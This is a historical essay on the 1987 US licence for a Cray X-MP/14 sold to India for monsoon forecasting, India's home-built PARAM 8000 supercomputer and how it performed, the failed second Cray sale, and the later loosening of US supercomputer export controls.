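# The US refusal of a Cray supercomputer to India, the PARAM 8000, and the lesson drawn for export controls

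## What India asked for and what Washington allowed, 1985 to 1989

In the popular version of the story, the United States refused in 1987 to sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted for forecasting the monsoon. India then founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which by 1991 had built its own supercomputer, the PARAM 8000. People now use the story to argue that export controls create foreign competitors.

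The United States refused to sell India the X-MP/24, made by Cray Research of Minneapolis, but licensed the sale of the X-MP/14, a smaller model in the same series. The sale took more than two years to arrange, and decades later a scientist who worked on the installation still called its conditions humiliating.

### Why a weather computer needed an export licence

A supercomputer is one of the fastest machines of its day at numerical calculation. In March 1987, Reuters counted about 300 modern installations, all in North America, Western Europe and Japan. The most advanced could make billions of calculations a second. India's computers were far slower. *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, a mid-1990s survey by the computer scientist L.M. Patnaik, lists the mainframes and minicomputers in the country when C-DAC began work and puts their peak power at under 10 megaflops, or 10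 million floating-point calculations a second.

Weather forecasters need fast computers because a forecast is useless once the weather it predicts has arrived. A numerical forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and computes, step by step, how air, heat and moisture move between the cells. A finer grid or a longer forecast requires far more arithmetic. The Christian Science Monitor, in *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, reported in December 1986 that the supercomputer could produce an accurate ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150. After 150 hours, six of the ten days would already have passed. A usable forecast four to ten days ahead would have been new for Indian farmers, who depended on the summer monsoon.

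The same machine was dual-use, meaning it had both civilian and military uses. *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, published by the Wisconsin Project in the 1990s, explained that a supercomputer can simulate the shock wave that detonates a nuclear warhead, or model the forces on a missile from launch to impact. It can also break codes. Inspectors would have trouble telling one use from another because, as a 1990 opinion article in The Washington Post pointed out, the calculations for air flowing around an aircraft's nose and wings are basically the same as those a missile designer needs.

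Cray therefore needed an export licence, which is government permission to sell a controlled product abroad. Such licences were common. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a paper hostile to the system, estimated that about 40 percent of American industrial exports required one. But several departments had a say in licences for supercomputers, and they disagreed about India.

Behind the disagreement were fears that India would use the machine for weapons and that the technology would leak to the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. India had exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, and the CIA's *India's Nuclear Procurement Strategy* (1982) described Indian efforts to get around international controls by buying sensitive technology on "gray markets". Officials who briefed John Gunther Dean before he became US ambassador in New Delhi in 1985 raised India's reliance on Soviet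 weapons and experts and the nuclear status it had claimed since 1974. But most of the members of Congress he met cared chiefly about keeping Pakistan from building a bomb. In his oral history, Dean recalled that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies leaned towards Pakistan and wondered which way India would go in the Cold War.

### The bargaining

India and the United States agreed on terms for technology transfer before they agreed on a machine. They concluded a memorandum of understanding in November 1984 and settled the procedures for it in May 1985, according to a minister's answer in *Import of advanced technology from USA* (1985), a record of the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, adds that India first gave assurances about nuclear use.

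Rajiv Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, then took the request to Ronald Reagan. Jagadish Shukla, a meteorologist who later helped set up the computer, writes in his memoir that Gandhi raised it over tea at the Waldorf Astoria in New York in 1985. As *Truth bombs about climate change* (Modi, 2025), a review of the memoir, retells the scene, Reagan agreed, and his National Security Council and other agencies tried to talk him out of it. Only Shukla's account supports the details of the hotel and the tea, but Reagan himself referred to the promise in a letter to Gandhi two years later. The letter included a condition missing from the anecdote, that the United States had agreed to sell only if the two sides could negotiate safeguards.

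Negotiating those safeguards took up most of 1986. American negotiators wanted Americans to operate the computer and wanted the right to make surprise inspections. India objected that both demands infringed its sovereignty. In December, after a year of deadlock, teams under Robert Dean of the White House staff (no relation to the ambassador) and A.P. Venkateswaran reached a tentative agreement. Its details were secret, but The Christian Science Monitor reported that Washington was widely believed to have dropped both demands. Sources close to the talks later told Reuters that each side had conceded more than its instructions allowed.

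The choice of machine was still open, but India's options were limited. It wanted at least two latest-model computers from Cray or its American rival Control Data. Some US officials were more willing to sell older technology. N. Seshagiri, who headed computer development for the Indian government, replied that if the Americans were throwing something "into the garbage pit", India would not pull it out. India also considered a Japanese supercomputer, the obvious way to put pressure on Washington. But in November 1986 the United States and Japan agreed on ground rules for competing over the sale, and Washington soon complained that the Japanese were not following them. A country that restricts exports of a technology alone can lose customers to a rival supplier, and an understanding with Tokyo reduced that risk.

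Ambassador Dean delivered Reagan's answer to Gandhi by hand on 25 March 1987. In the letter, now in the National Security Archive (1987), Reagan accepted the package that officials had initialled in New Delhi in December as "a satisfactory base for the export of a supercomputer to India". He did not name a model. The supercomputer came first on a list of favours that also included an early satellite launch and American technology for the Light Combat Aircraft, a fighter India was developing.

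Two days later The New York Times reported that the machine on offer was less powerful than the one India had sought. An Indian official told Reuters that if this was true, the Americans "have not been sensitive to Indian concerns". The US embassy replied that India was getting a "powerful supercomputer relevant to its needs", but it would not discuss whether this was the one India had asked for.

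India took about six months to accept. The monsoon failed that summer, and ThePrint's *Delayed rains, a supercomputer & Rajiv Gandhi under pressure* puts the season's rainfall deficit at 19 percent and the number of people affected at about 300 million. On 9 October 1987, less than two weeks before Gandhi was due in Washington, the ambassador and India's foreign secretary signed two agreements. The Los Angeles Times article *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that the first covered the sale of an X-MP/14 and the second set guidelines for future American computer exports to India. A later sale to the Indian Institute of Science, which was not completed, tested those guidelines. Washington considered the X-MP/24 too sophisticated to release, for security reasons.

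The licence was still generous by the standards of the time. Until then Cray had sold the X-MP/14 only to Washington's Western allies and to the Arabian-American Oil Company, and no non-Western country had bought a computer of this kind from the United States. The White House spokesman, Marlin Fitzwater, said that the growing technology relationship with India included "technology to permit the manufacture of computers". That does not fit well with the idea that the United States had a blanket policy of keeping India out of computing. Critics in India, however, spoke of "second-rate technology".

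### How much smaller was the machine?

In Cray's model numbers, the first digit after the slash is the number of processors, and the remaining digits give the memory in millions of words (a word is the unit of data the processor handles at once). The X-MP/24 had two processors and the X-MP/14 had one, but both had four million words of memory.

The Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987) records that on 12 November a member of the upper house asked why India was buying an inferior computer. K. Natwar Singh, minister of state for external affairs, replied that the X-MP/24 "is not considered releasable", but that the X-MP/14 contained "exactly the same technology" and identical processors, at a lower capacity. The machine Washington allowed had half the processing power of the one it refused, but the same generation of processor. On the hardware, then, Singh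 was more accurate than the official quoted by Reuters in March, whose complaint followed talk of a machine "generations inferior" to the one requested.

Singh also said that the X-MP/14 "meets India's needs", but this claim deserves less trust. In a private letter a month earlier, also in the National Security Archive (1987), Gandhi had told Reagan that he hoped the model would "be upgraded quickly to fully meet our requirements". This suggests that he regarded the purchase as a first instalment. He got some grounds for this hope at the White House on 20 October, when Reagan announced that the two leaders would consult regularly so that supercomputer exports to India kept up with scientific advances "while at the same time safeguarding U.S. technology" (Reagan Library, 1987). In the same appearance, Gandhi said that India had no intention of producing nuclear weapons "unless constrained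 to do so", a qualification that is unlikely to have reassured the Pentagon.

### Fences, guards and a locked room

The computer went to the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) in New Delhi. According to NCMRWF's history of its computers, it was a Cray X-MP/14 with one processor and four million words of memory, and it was dedicated to the nation on 25 March 1989. That was exactly two years after the ambassador delivered Reagan's letter.

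Most of what has been said publicly about the conditions of use comes from Shukla. By his account, India had to surround the building with high fences and several layers of guards with rifles, and only Cray employees and American citizens could enter the computer room. He was the only person of Indian origin the agreement let in. He was not an American citizen at the time, but he worked at the University of Maryland and had used supercomputers at NASA. He served as go-between for the American staff and the Indian researchers whose data the machine processed. Shukla described the arrangement again at a discussion of his book in Delhi, covered in ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby*.

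Other accounts support the outline. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, wrote that the Americans sold the machine "under strict conditions" and kept it under direct US security until 1994. If Shukla's memory is right, the concession reported in the press in December 1986 meant less than it seemed. Washington may have stopped insisting in principle that Americans operate the computer, but a rule that kept nearly all Indians out of the room had much the same effect. The rule also addressed both American fears, because those controlling entry could decide who ran programs and who saw the hardware.

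American agencies also wanted strict limits on access to supercomputers at home. At a meeting in August 1985, summarised in a declassified CIA document, all except the Department of Energy and the White House science office wanted to bar citizens of Soviet-bloc countries from any supercomputer that the US government owned and operated. India was not in that bloc, but it faced similar restrictions on supercomputers within its own borders.

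There is some evidence that the rules worked as Washington intended. In 1993 The Washington Post described an Indian newspaper report that engineers working on the Light Combat Aircraft and on missiles had tried to use the weather centre's Cray and been turned away. The story appears on a Cray history site under the heading *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021). Cray officials, who had a commercial interest in the matter, cited the episode as proof that safeguards prevented diversion. The Indian press had presented it as a complaint about "American highhandedness", so both sides agreed that the engineers had been refused. The episode shows that Indian weapons engineers wanted time on a supercomputer and had to look elsewhere, but a single refusal does not prove that nobody ever ran a military calculation on the machine.

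### Where the accounts disagree

Reports of the supercomputer's price range from about $10 million to $20 million. The Christian Science Monitor reported $15 million in December 1986, before the parties had settled on a model, and the Los Angeles Times reported $20 million when they signed. Shukla remembers paying "full list price", about $10 million. *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice*, a 1994 article in Down To Earth, gives Rs 200 million, or between $12 million and $15 million at the exchange rates of the late 1980s. Some of the difference may come from whether each figure covers the computer alone or also includes storage, installation and support. Neither leader mentioned a price in his letter, and Singh gave none to parliament.

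The answer to parliament and the weather centre's own description both identify the model Washington licensed in 1987 as the X-MP/14. They outweigh a passing reference in *C-Dac, Cray Vie For Computer Deal*, a 1997 newspaper report by Ahmed, which calls the centre's computer an X-MP/216. By Cray's numbering, an X-MP/216 would have two processors and sixteen million words of memory, more than the machine Washington had refused. NCMRWF lists no new computer between 1989 and 2001, but an upgrade to the X-MP in those years, of the sort Gandhi had asked for, would explain the number. The leaders' letters are the best evidence for how the negotiation went. Shukla is the best witness to daily life around the machine, but a weaker one on dates and sums of money.

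### Did an Indian supercomputer project change Washington's mind?

Montek Singh Ahluwalia, a former deputy chairman of India's Planning Commission, spoke at the same Delhi discussion as Shukla. He said the Americans dropped their reluctance because Gandhi had set C-DAC to work on an Indian supercomputer and because the Cray model was getting old.

The dates contradict the first reason. Officials initialled the safeguards in December 1986, Reagan accepted them in March 1987, and the governments signed in October 1987. C-DAC started in August 1988, by Patnaik's account almost from scratch, and took about two years to produce a first prototype. When the Cray went into service in March 1989, C-DAC was seven months old and had not yet built a computer.

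Ahluwalia may have been thinking of the plan for an Indian machine, which predates C-DAC. Patnaik dates the decision to launch a national supercomputing programme to 1987, and a timeline in Indian lecture slides from 1995, kept by the Archives at NCBS, starts with parallel computing in 1986. So American officials could have heard of Indian ambitions during the talks. But they had agreed to the principle of a sale in 1985 and to the safeguards in 1986, and any leverage the Indian plan gave Gandhi in 1987 did not get him the second processor. Patnaik also puts cause and effect the other way round, naming the delays in getting the Cray as a major motive for the Indian programme.

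Ahluwalia's second reason fits the evidence better, since some American officials had favoured selling India older technology from the start. The two men closest to the sale put more weight on the White House's role. Shukla said that Reagan "wanted to give the computer" and that the security agencies tried to stop him. Ambassador Dean credited Robert Dean with getting top-level clearance for what the ambassador called an exception to American practice. He concluded that where the United States refuses to export a technology, other countries will sell it instead.

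## Building the PARAM 8000 and measuring what it could do

When India founded C-DAC, it had already signed an agreement, in October 1987, to buy a Cray X-MP/14. *The Little Known Story of How India's First Indigenous Supercomputer Amazed the World*, a popular account from The Better India, dates C-DAC's creation to March 1988, and Patnaik dates the start of its first mission to that August. C-DAC's own summaries tend to omit the licence. In *Supercomputing in India*, Kuvelkar (2019), a senior director of the centre, told a winter school that the sale was denied and that the government then set up C-DAC.

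### Why build a supercomputer with a Cray on the way?

Patnaik cites as motives both the delays in getting the Cray and a "firm belief" that India had the talent to develop the technology itself. The limits on who could use the Cray were probably a further motive. Martin and Raghuram report that the United States had blocked its use for space and nuclear research, and that the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) and a defence research group called ANURAG therefore built their own computers.

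Some of the work began before the US refusal. The National Aerospace Laboratories in Bangalore started a parallel computer called Flosolver in 1986 and had it running by the end of that year, months before Reagan wrote to Gandhi. According to Patnaik, the laboratory built it because its UNIVAC mainframe could not cope with its airflow calculations and researchers abroad were building parallel machines. In February 1988 C-DOT, the state developer of telephone exchanges, signed a contract for another parallel computer, intended mainly for weather forecasting and radio astronomy. Financial constraints also made it difficult for India to buy many supercomputers, according to Dash (1993) in *Modification of T21 Global Circulation Model for Implementation on Parallel-Processing System*.

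India would therefore probably have built parallel computers even without the quarrel over the Cray. But the quarrel helps explain why the government gave one of these projects a national mission, a large budget and a three-year deadline.

### The first mission

C-DAC had to deliver a parallel computer with a peak speed of 1 gigaflops (1,000 megaflops) by 1991. Peak speed is the speed a machine would reach if every processor calculated without pause. Kuvelkar also lists less famous goals, including "plausible" sustained speed on a range of scientific programs and three or four large working applications.

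He puts the budget at Rs 300 million, while Patnaik puts it at Rs 375 million. Patnaik converts his figure to about $12 million, which reflects the weaker rupee of the mid-1990s. At late-1980s exchange rates, Rs 375 million was worth between $22 million and $28 million.

The centre began with a small core team and had 200 scientists and engineers by the end of 1992, at its Pune headquarters and in Bangalore and Delhi. Kuvelkar counts 300 person-years of work on the PARAM 8000 and dates its delivery to July 1991. Patnaik dates it to August and says the project finished on time and within budget. He took his details of the PARAM machines from a technical report by Vijay Bhatkar, the electrical engineer who ran C-DAC, so that claim is largely the centre's assessment of its own work. Both sources agree that the project met its deadline, though their delivery dates differ by a month.

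According to The Better India, Bhatkar had promised Gandhi that the whole effort, including the new institution, would take less time than importing a Cray and cost less than one. C-DAC kept the first promise, taking three years, while nearly four passed between Gandhi's request to Reagan and the inauguration of the X-MP/14. It seems doubtful that C-DAC kept the second, because even the lower budget was 50 percent more than the Rs 200 million that Down To Earth gives for the Cray. The account of the conversation may also be embellished. In Outlook's 1998 article *100,000,000,000 Barks And Bytes*, Gandhi reacts to the refusal of a second Cray, and an official named K.P.P. Nambiar puts the question to Bhatkar.

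### How the machine worked

A Cray got its speed from a few very fast vector processors, which perform the same operation on long lists of numbers, one item after another. The PARAM 8000 was a parallel computer, which splits a problem among many processors working at once. It used up to 256 transputers, microprocessors from the British company Inmos with built-in links for joining many chips together. Each transputer had a peak speed of 4.25 megaflops, less than a fiftieth that of a single X-MP processor.

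Each transputer and its memory formed a node, and a node could read only its own memory. If it needed a number stored on another node, that node had to send the number as a message. To forecast the weather, for example, a programmer might give each node a band of latitudes. Each node would compute one time step for its band, exchange the values along its edges with its neighbours, and go on to the next step. Nodes did no arithmetic while waiting for messages. The programmer also had to decide what each node sent and when, so moving a program from a Cray meant rewriting much of it.

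Users accessed the PARAM 8000 through an ordinary computer, such as a PC or a Sun workstation. The system could divide its nodes into separate groups so that several people could run programs at once.

C-DAC wrote a software environment for the machine and named it PARAS, after a mythical stone that turns iron into gold. It gave programmers tools for writing and testing parallel programs. C-DAC described the core of a later version as a small operating system that managed each node's memory and tasks and carried messages between nodes. Users still needed a lot of help, and C-DAC trained more than 200 scientists and engineers and worked with over 20 universities, laboratories and companies to adapt their programs.

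The circuit boards, system design and software were Indian, and the software came to more than a million lines of code over the first two models. The chips were imported, including the transputer on which C-DAC based its design. In Geospatial World's *How US sanctions spurred India to develop high-performance computing*, a former deputy director of India's space agency explains that the US embargo did not cover the transputer because it was "an English device".

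That independence ended at the start of 1992, when C-DAC concluded that the transputer was too weak and adopted the i860, a processor from the American company Intel. The i860 had a claimed peak of 60 megaflops, about 14 times the transputer's. In the new model, the PARAM 8600, each i860 did the calculating and four transputers handled its messages. C-DAC kept PARAS much the same, so users could move their programs across easily.

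BARC and the National Aerospace Laboratories also built machines around the i860, so by the early 1990s three of India's home-grown supercomputers relied on the same American chip. American controls had made a finished supercomputer hard to get, but Indian engineers could still obtain the processors and build their own.

### Peak speed and working speed

The full PARAM 8000 had 256 nodes, each with a peak speed of 4.25 megaflops, for a combined peak of 1,088 megaflops, just over the target. Patnaik reports that it sustained only 100 to 200 megaflops on real programs. He relied on Bhatkar's report, so this figure probably came from C-DAC, which had no reason to understate its own machine's speed.

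A Cray also ran well below its peak speed. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) ran a four-processor X-MP from 1986 to 1990. NCAR's *CRI Cray X-MP* lists a peak of 941 megaflops and an average of 225 on the centre's normal workload. Dividing these figures by four gives an estimate for the model that Washington licensed to India, and dividing them by two gives an estimate for the one it refused.

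| Machine | Main processors | Peak (megaflops) | Sustained (megaflops) | Sustained share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray X-MP/14 (licensed) | 1 | about 235 | about 56 | 24% |
| Cray X-MP/24 (refused) | 2 | about 470 | about 113 | 24% |
| PARAM 8000 | 256 transputers | 1,088 | 100–200 | 9–18% |
| PARAM 8600 | 16 i860s | about 960 | 100–200 | 10–21% |

On paper, the PARAM 8000 was more than four times as fast as the Cray in New Delhi. In actual use, it was between two and three and a half times as fast as that machine, and ranged from slightly slower than the X-MP/24 to nearly twice as fast. Even these comparisons may favor the PARAM 8000, because NCAR averaged over everything its scientists ran, whereas the PARAM figures come from programs adapted to it. Still, within three years, a team starting almost from scratch had built a computer that could roughly match the machine India had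 been refused on suitable work.

The PARAM 8000 was also well ahead of its Indian rivals. Patnaik gives a sustained speed of over 15 megaflops for Flosolver, and over 30 for a 128-processor machine from ANURAG. But the X-MP was old by then. NCAR switched off its own in September 1990, after a newer Cray had arrived, and C-DAC did not deliver the PARAM 8000 until the following summer. Chips were also improving quickly. In the 8600 row, 16 of Intel's processors did about as much work as 256 transputers.

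Processing radar images was one kind of work that suited the PARAM. India's space agency needed to process images from a European satellite, and the American gatekeeper at the weather centre effectively ruled out using the Cray. According to Geospatial World, an eight-node PARAM processed an image in 40 minutes, down from eight hours on a VAX-11/780 with an added vector processor. That older machine was much weaker than a Cray. But the agency had also tried Flosolver and BARC's computer, and communication between processors had been the bottleneck on both.

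### Zurich and the "second fastest" claim

The full PARAM 8000 could not have gone much above 1 gigaflops even in theory, so the 5 gigaflops in the popular story is wrong. The Better India writes that the machine reached that speed in a benchmark test, which made it the second fastest supercomputer in the world. The figure may belong to a later model, since about 80 i860s would have a combined peak of about 5 gigaflops.

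The ranking probably goes back to CONPAR 90, a European meeting on parallel computing in Zurich, where C-DAC took a 64-node prototype in September 1990. The proceedings, *CONPAR 90*, edited by Burkhart (1990), lists Bhatkar as one of two invited speakers and a "Computation Race" among the conference events. Burkhart wrote the preface in June, before the meeting, so the book contains the rules of the race but no results.

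By 1998, some people were making a narrower claim, that the prototype came second only to an American machine among those that ran at the show. That is possible, though it rests on later retellings and not on a published result. The prototype could not have been second in the world, because 64 transputers had a combined peak of 272 megaflops, less than a third of that of the X-MP which NCAR retired the same month. Patnaik more believably claims that people at the conference saw an Indian parallel computer comparable to those developed in Europe.

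The Better India also quotes a headline from an American newspaper, "Denied supercomputer, Angry India does it!", without naming the paper or giving the date. The headline cannot be traced to any publication of the time, so writers who use it as evidence of how Americans reacted are relying on an anecdote.

### Moving the weather program

India had wanted a supercomputer for weather forecasting, so the fairest test of the Indian machines was whether they could do the Cray's job. On 23 November 1992, India's Department of Science and Technology called a meeting on future supercomputers for medium-range forecasting. It later invited the developers of Indian parallel computers to adapt the weather centre's program to their machines. *Usability of parallel processing computers in numerical weather prediction* (Sinha and Nanjundiah, 1998) explains that every team was to run the same model from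 the same starting data. The department wanted to learn how well the machines performed and whether they could handle a large application "with reasonable ease".

The Cray they had to match was an X-MP/216, according to both Dash and Patnaik, rather than the original X-MP/14. By 1993 the weather centre evidently had the two processors that Washington had refused in 1987.

The program, T-80, was hard to divide among processors. It had about 50,000 lines and described the atmosphere as a sum of waves spanning the whole globe. To find the strength of each wave, the computer has to add up contributions from every latitude. This suits a vector processor, which works best on long lists of numbers. If a machine divides the latitudes among its processors, all the processors must combine their partial sums at every step.

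Nanjundiah (2008), in *HPC*, a survey of computing for climate models, works out the cost. Suppose that *n* processors pass their partial sums around a ring and then send the total back. If one message takes time *t*<sub>c</sub> and one addition takes *t*<sub>s</sub>, the whole operation takes

2(*n* − 1)*t*<sub>c</sub> + (*n* − 1)*t*<sub>s</sub>.

When the number of processors doubles from four to eight, each one's share of the other calculations halves, but the number of message times rises from 6 to 14. Adding the sums in pairs would reduce the 14 to 6, but the Indian machines could not send all the paired messages at once, and the method could not guarantee identical results to the last digit. The time spent on messages slowed Flosolver badly, because its builders had moved to the much faster i860 but kept a slow connection between processors.

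The first results favoured the Cray. Dash found that 16 processors of C-DOT's machine ran a smaller weather model about eight times slower than a single X-MP processor. Down To Earth reported in 1994 that a four-processor Flosolver also took longer than the Cray on the centre's own program. The Flosolver's chief designer, U.N. Sinha, expected an eight-processor version to match the Cray for Rs 5 million, a fortieth of the Cray's price.

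*Global Spectral Medium-Range Weather Forecasting-Model on PARAM* (Purohit, 1996) describes C-DAC's work moving the same program to the PARAM 8600. Outlook later published timings for a day's weather analysis, evidently with T-80. PARAM needed 55 minutes and the Cray 25, or 15 when "clubbed with another Cray", which probably means using both of its processors. PARAM was therefore less than half as fast as one Cray processor on the program for which India had wanted a supercomputer, although the sustained speeds in the table suggested it would be faster. The article is friendly to C-DAC, so it is unlikely to understate PARAM's speed.

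Lokesh Bhasin, a former C-DAC engineer who had worked on the conversion, was blunter, telling Martin and Raghuram in 1996 that "it did not give exact results." He also complained that the speedup was inadequate and the performance unstable, and compared the difference between a Cray and a PARAM to that between a product and a prototype. By then Bhasin worked for Silicon Graphics-Cray Research, which was trying to sell Crays in India. Bhatkar replied that the program had been "meant for Cray" and that PARAM had met the benchmarks anyway. He showed the reporters a test in which running time fell drastically, and attributed preferences for Western machines to a "colonial, slavish" mentality.

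Outlook's timings support Bhasin's complaint about speed, whatever interest his employer had. Bhatkar was also right that the program favoured the Cray. Researchers in Bangalore later spent about three years rewriting it, partly to remove instructions specific to Cray machines. But a weather service that needed a forecast every day could reasonably prefer the computer that already ran its program.

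In 1998 a critic named Basu wrote that all the Indian conversions had scaled poorly, meaning that extra processors added too little speed. Sinha and Nanjundiah, who had both worked on Flosolver, answered that leading weather models scaled no better on large Cray and Fujitsu computers. This was a fair defence of the engineering, since it attributed much of the problem to the mathematics of the model. C-DAC's later designs were faster. In early 1997 Ahmed reported that a version of the PARAM 9000 ran T-80 about twice as well as the X-MP/216.

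The Indian machine that eventually replaced the Cray was BARC's Anupam. BARC discussed a high-performance computer with C-DAC in 1991 and 1992, then decided to build its own from standard i860 boards supplied by the Indian company Wipro. The first version had eight processors and reached 52 megaflops on a common test that solves a large set of equations. In *High Performance Computing for Weather Prediction*, Dhekne, the head of BARC's computer division, reported in 2005 that an Anupam system had replaced the X-MP/216 and had produced the weather centre's forecasts for five years. Nanjundiah also records its use for daily forecasting.

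An Indian-built computer, Anupam, took on the work for which India had wanted the Cray, but only from about 2000, more than ten years after the X-MP went into service. It soon shared that work with a 28.8-gigaflop Cray SV1, which was the weather centre's next purchase, in 2001, according to NCMRWF.

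## The second Cray sale, looser controls and the first argument over the lesson

Soon after the X-MP went into service in New Delhi, Cray Research built another for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but it never left Wisconsin. By March 1993, machine no. 1205 had stood in Cray's factory for about three years. Engineers had removed its casing and were using its insides to test replacement parts for other computers. Auerbach (1993) reported this in The Washington Post, in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, and quoted people who drew opposite lessons from it.

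### How the sale failed

Cray applied for an export licence in 1990. Officials in the Bush administration then argued for two years about how to keep the institute's scientists from using the machine to design nuclear weapons and missiles. Halan (1993), in *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers*, repeats a trade newsletter's report that Washington also wanted to place Cray employees at the institute. The Indian government refused, although it had accepted a similar arrangement at the weather centre, and gave up on the sale in December 1992. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, says the review took four years, but he also dates the application to 1990 and the collapse of the sale to 1993, so Auerbach's figure of two years seems closer.

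Opponents were already objecting in April 1990, when The Washington Post printed an opinion article attacking a "small group of Bush administration officials" who wanted to sell supercomputers to Brazil, Israel and India. Sales to universities were a particular worry. The Wisconsin Project's *Designing the Third World Bomb* gives the example of the University of São Paulo, where IBM hoped to make a sale. A group on the campus had secretly built small uranium centrifuges and a laboratory-scale plant for extracting plutonium, and its staff belonged to the university that would own the computer. Guards at a weather centre could turn away anyone who was not a forecaster, but such a rule is much harder to apply at a research institute, which buys a supercomputer for many kinds of scientist to use.

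By the time India withdrew, the X-MP's technology was 11 years old, and Cray could not find another buyer.

### A lost customer or a successful delay?

Lisa Kjaer, who ran international trade affairs in Cray's Washington office, told Auerbach that the US government had "essentially created competition for Cray". India could now buy a machine that was cheaper, needed no hard currency and supported its own industry. She thought the Cray was the better product, but not by enough to overcome India's anger at having to give up control over its use. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the affair a "horror story" for both American business and nonproliferation. India could use its own computers in its nuclear programme without asking anyone, and could sell them to countries Washington would have refused.

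Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, said the fact that India had to build its own computer "vindicates our policy". He argued that if somebody could make a pistol, that was no reason to sell him an assault rifle.

Kjaer and Workman objected to lost sales and lost control over use, but Milhollin gave weight to the time and computing power denied to India. Johnston found both camps still using the case years later. Senator David Durenberger of Minnesota, Cray's home state, called it a "total failure" of licensing, while nonproliferation advocates dismissed it as a "straw man". They said the delay had held back India's covert weapons work, and that American firms had not lost a market to foreign rivals, since India would not have had to build its own machine if anyone else had been offering an equivalent.

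The dates fit neither side's argument well. C-DAC was already about two years old when the licensing dispute began in 1990, so the dispute cannot have caused the project. At most, it improved the home market for C-DAC's machines. The project may well have influenced the dispute instead, because a government with its own supercomputer could more easily lose patience with Washington.

An immediate licence would have given the institute its X-MP in about 1990. The PARAM arrived roughly a year later and was faster than a single X-MP processor on programs adapted to it. India therefore lost about a year and had to do considerable work rewriting software.

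The missing machine probably didn't matter much to bomb designers either. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, summarised a study that the US Department of Energy finished a month after India's nuclear tests of May 1998. According to the study, the benefit of a faster computer depended on how complex the weapon was and, even more, on having good test data. Personal computers were adequate for simple designs. With its new test results, India might now make better use of machines several times more powerful than an X-MP.

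Milhollin's case is stronger on safeguards. Selling the Cray was safer than leaving India to use a PARAM that no American could inspect, but only if supervision worked. Otherwise, the sale would have just added to India's computing power. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it is easy to hide what a computer is used for, and that checking properly would be expensive and intrusive and would require experts. American inspectors usually confirmed only that the machine was still where it was supposed to be.

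### How much competition did PARAM offer?

Auerbach counted 14 PARAM buyers by March 1993, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian research institutes. That October, Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) counted 24 machines sold, 20 of them in India. Two of the four exports were 128-node models for Russia's Institute of Computer Aided Design. Three years later, Martin and Raghuram put the total at 30, still with four abroad. C-DAC had thus sold 24 machines in about two years, but only about six in the next three.

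The count of exports may be slightly low. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study of computer controls, listed PARAM installations in five foreign countries, including France. Even so, the business was small. At the $350,000 that Auerbach gives as PARAM's price, 30 machines would have brought in $10.5 million, about the price of no. 1205. Larger models presumably cost more, but even at three times that average, total sales would only have equaled the price of three Crays. A buyer with $350,000 to spend was also unlikely to have been considering a $10 million computer.

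The $350,000 also does not seem to have bought the performance that made PARAM sound so threatening. Auerbach wrote that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray meant for Bangalore. The newsletter that Halan posted gives that model a peak of 6 gigaflops with 256 parallel processors. Dividing by 28 gives about 214 megaflops, close to the peak speed of one X-MP processor. Auerbach therefore appears to have compared the theoretical speed of the largest PARAM with that of a small, old Cray, while $350,000 was probably the price of a much smaller PARAM.

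Cray had serious competitors in these years. *Supercomputers going cheep*, a 1997 news item kept on a Cray history site, reports that Cray's market share fell from 80 percent in 1991 to 74 percent in 1993 and kept shrinking. Cray blamed rivals including the Japanese company NEC, which it accused of selling supercomputers for between a fifth and a half of what they cost to develop. NEC denied this. Kjaer was right that Cray had lost an Indian customer, but C-DAC was a minor part of the company's troubles.

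### Which computers could anyone control?

The industry wanted looser rules. According to Johnston, it cited no case more often than India's when it complained about licensing delays. The lobbying had some effect on the Clinton administration, which took office a month after India abandoned the sale.

From 1991 the United States and Japan defined a supercomputer as any machine above 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. For a scientific computer, one MTOPS is roughly one megaflops, but the unit also accounts for other kinds of arithmetic and the length of the numbers a machine handles. An X-MP processor, with a peak of about 235 megaflops, was just over the limit. In February 1994 the limit rose to 1,500 MTOPS. If India had waited another 14 months, no. 1205 would have been far below the supercomputer threshold.

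The Commerce and Defense Departments then commissioned the Stanford study to find out where a limit made sense. Goodman and colleagues argued that controls rest on three premises: that some important military problems require very fast computers, that some hostile or worrying countries are able to tackle those problems, and that governments can keep the computers from them. The last premise means that a useful limit must be above the speed of computers that governments can't control. Manufacturers sold workstations by the thousand through chains of dealers and often did not know who ended up with them. Owners could make many models faster by plugging in more processors. An electronics industry group quoted by Johnston compared the process to "a Lego set".

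The Stanford team put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Among military uses that needed more than the 1995 floor, they found a cluster of research applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a cluster of military operations starting at about 10,000. A sensible limit would lie between the floor and the first applications worth protecting, but that gap was already narrow and the floor was rising.

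In January 1996 the administration sorted countries into four tiers. Allies in tier 1 needed no licences, and tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, faced a near-total ban. India was in tier 3 with China, Russia, Pakistan and Israel. A civilian buyer there could import a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence, while the limit for a military or weapons-related buyer was 2,000. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes what happened next.

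| From | Licence needed above (civilian buyer in India) | Licence needed above (military or weapons-related buyer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
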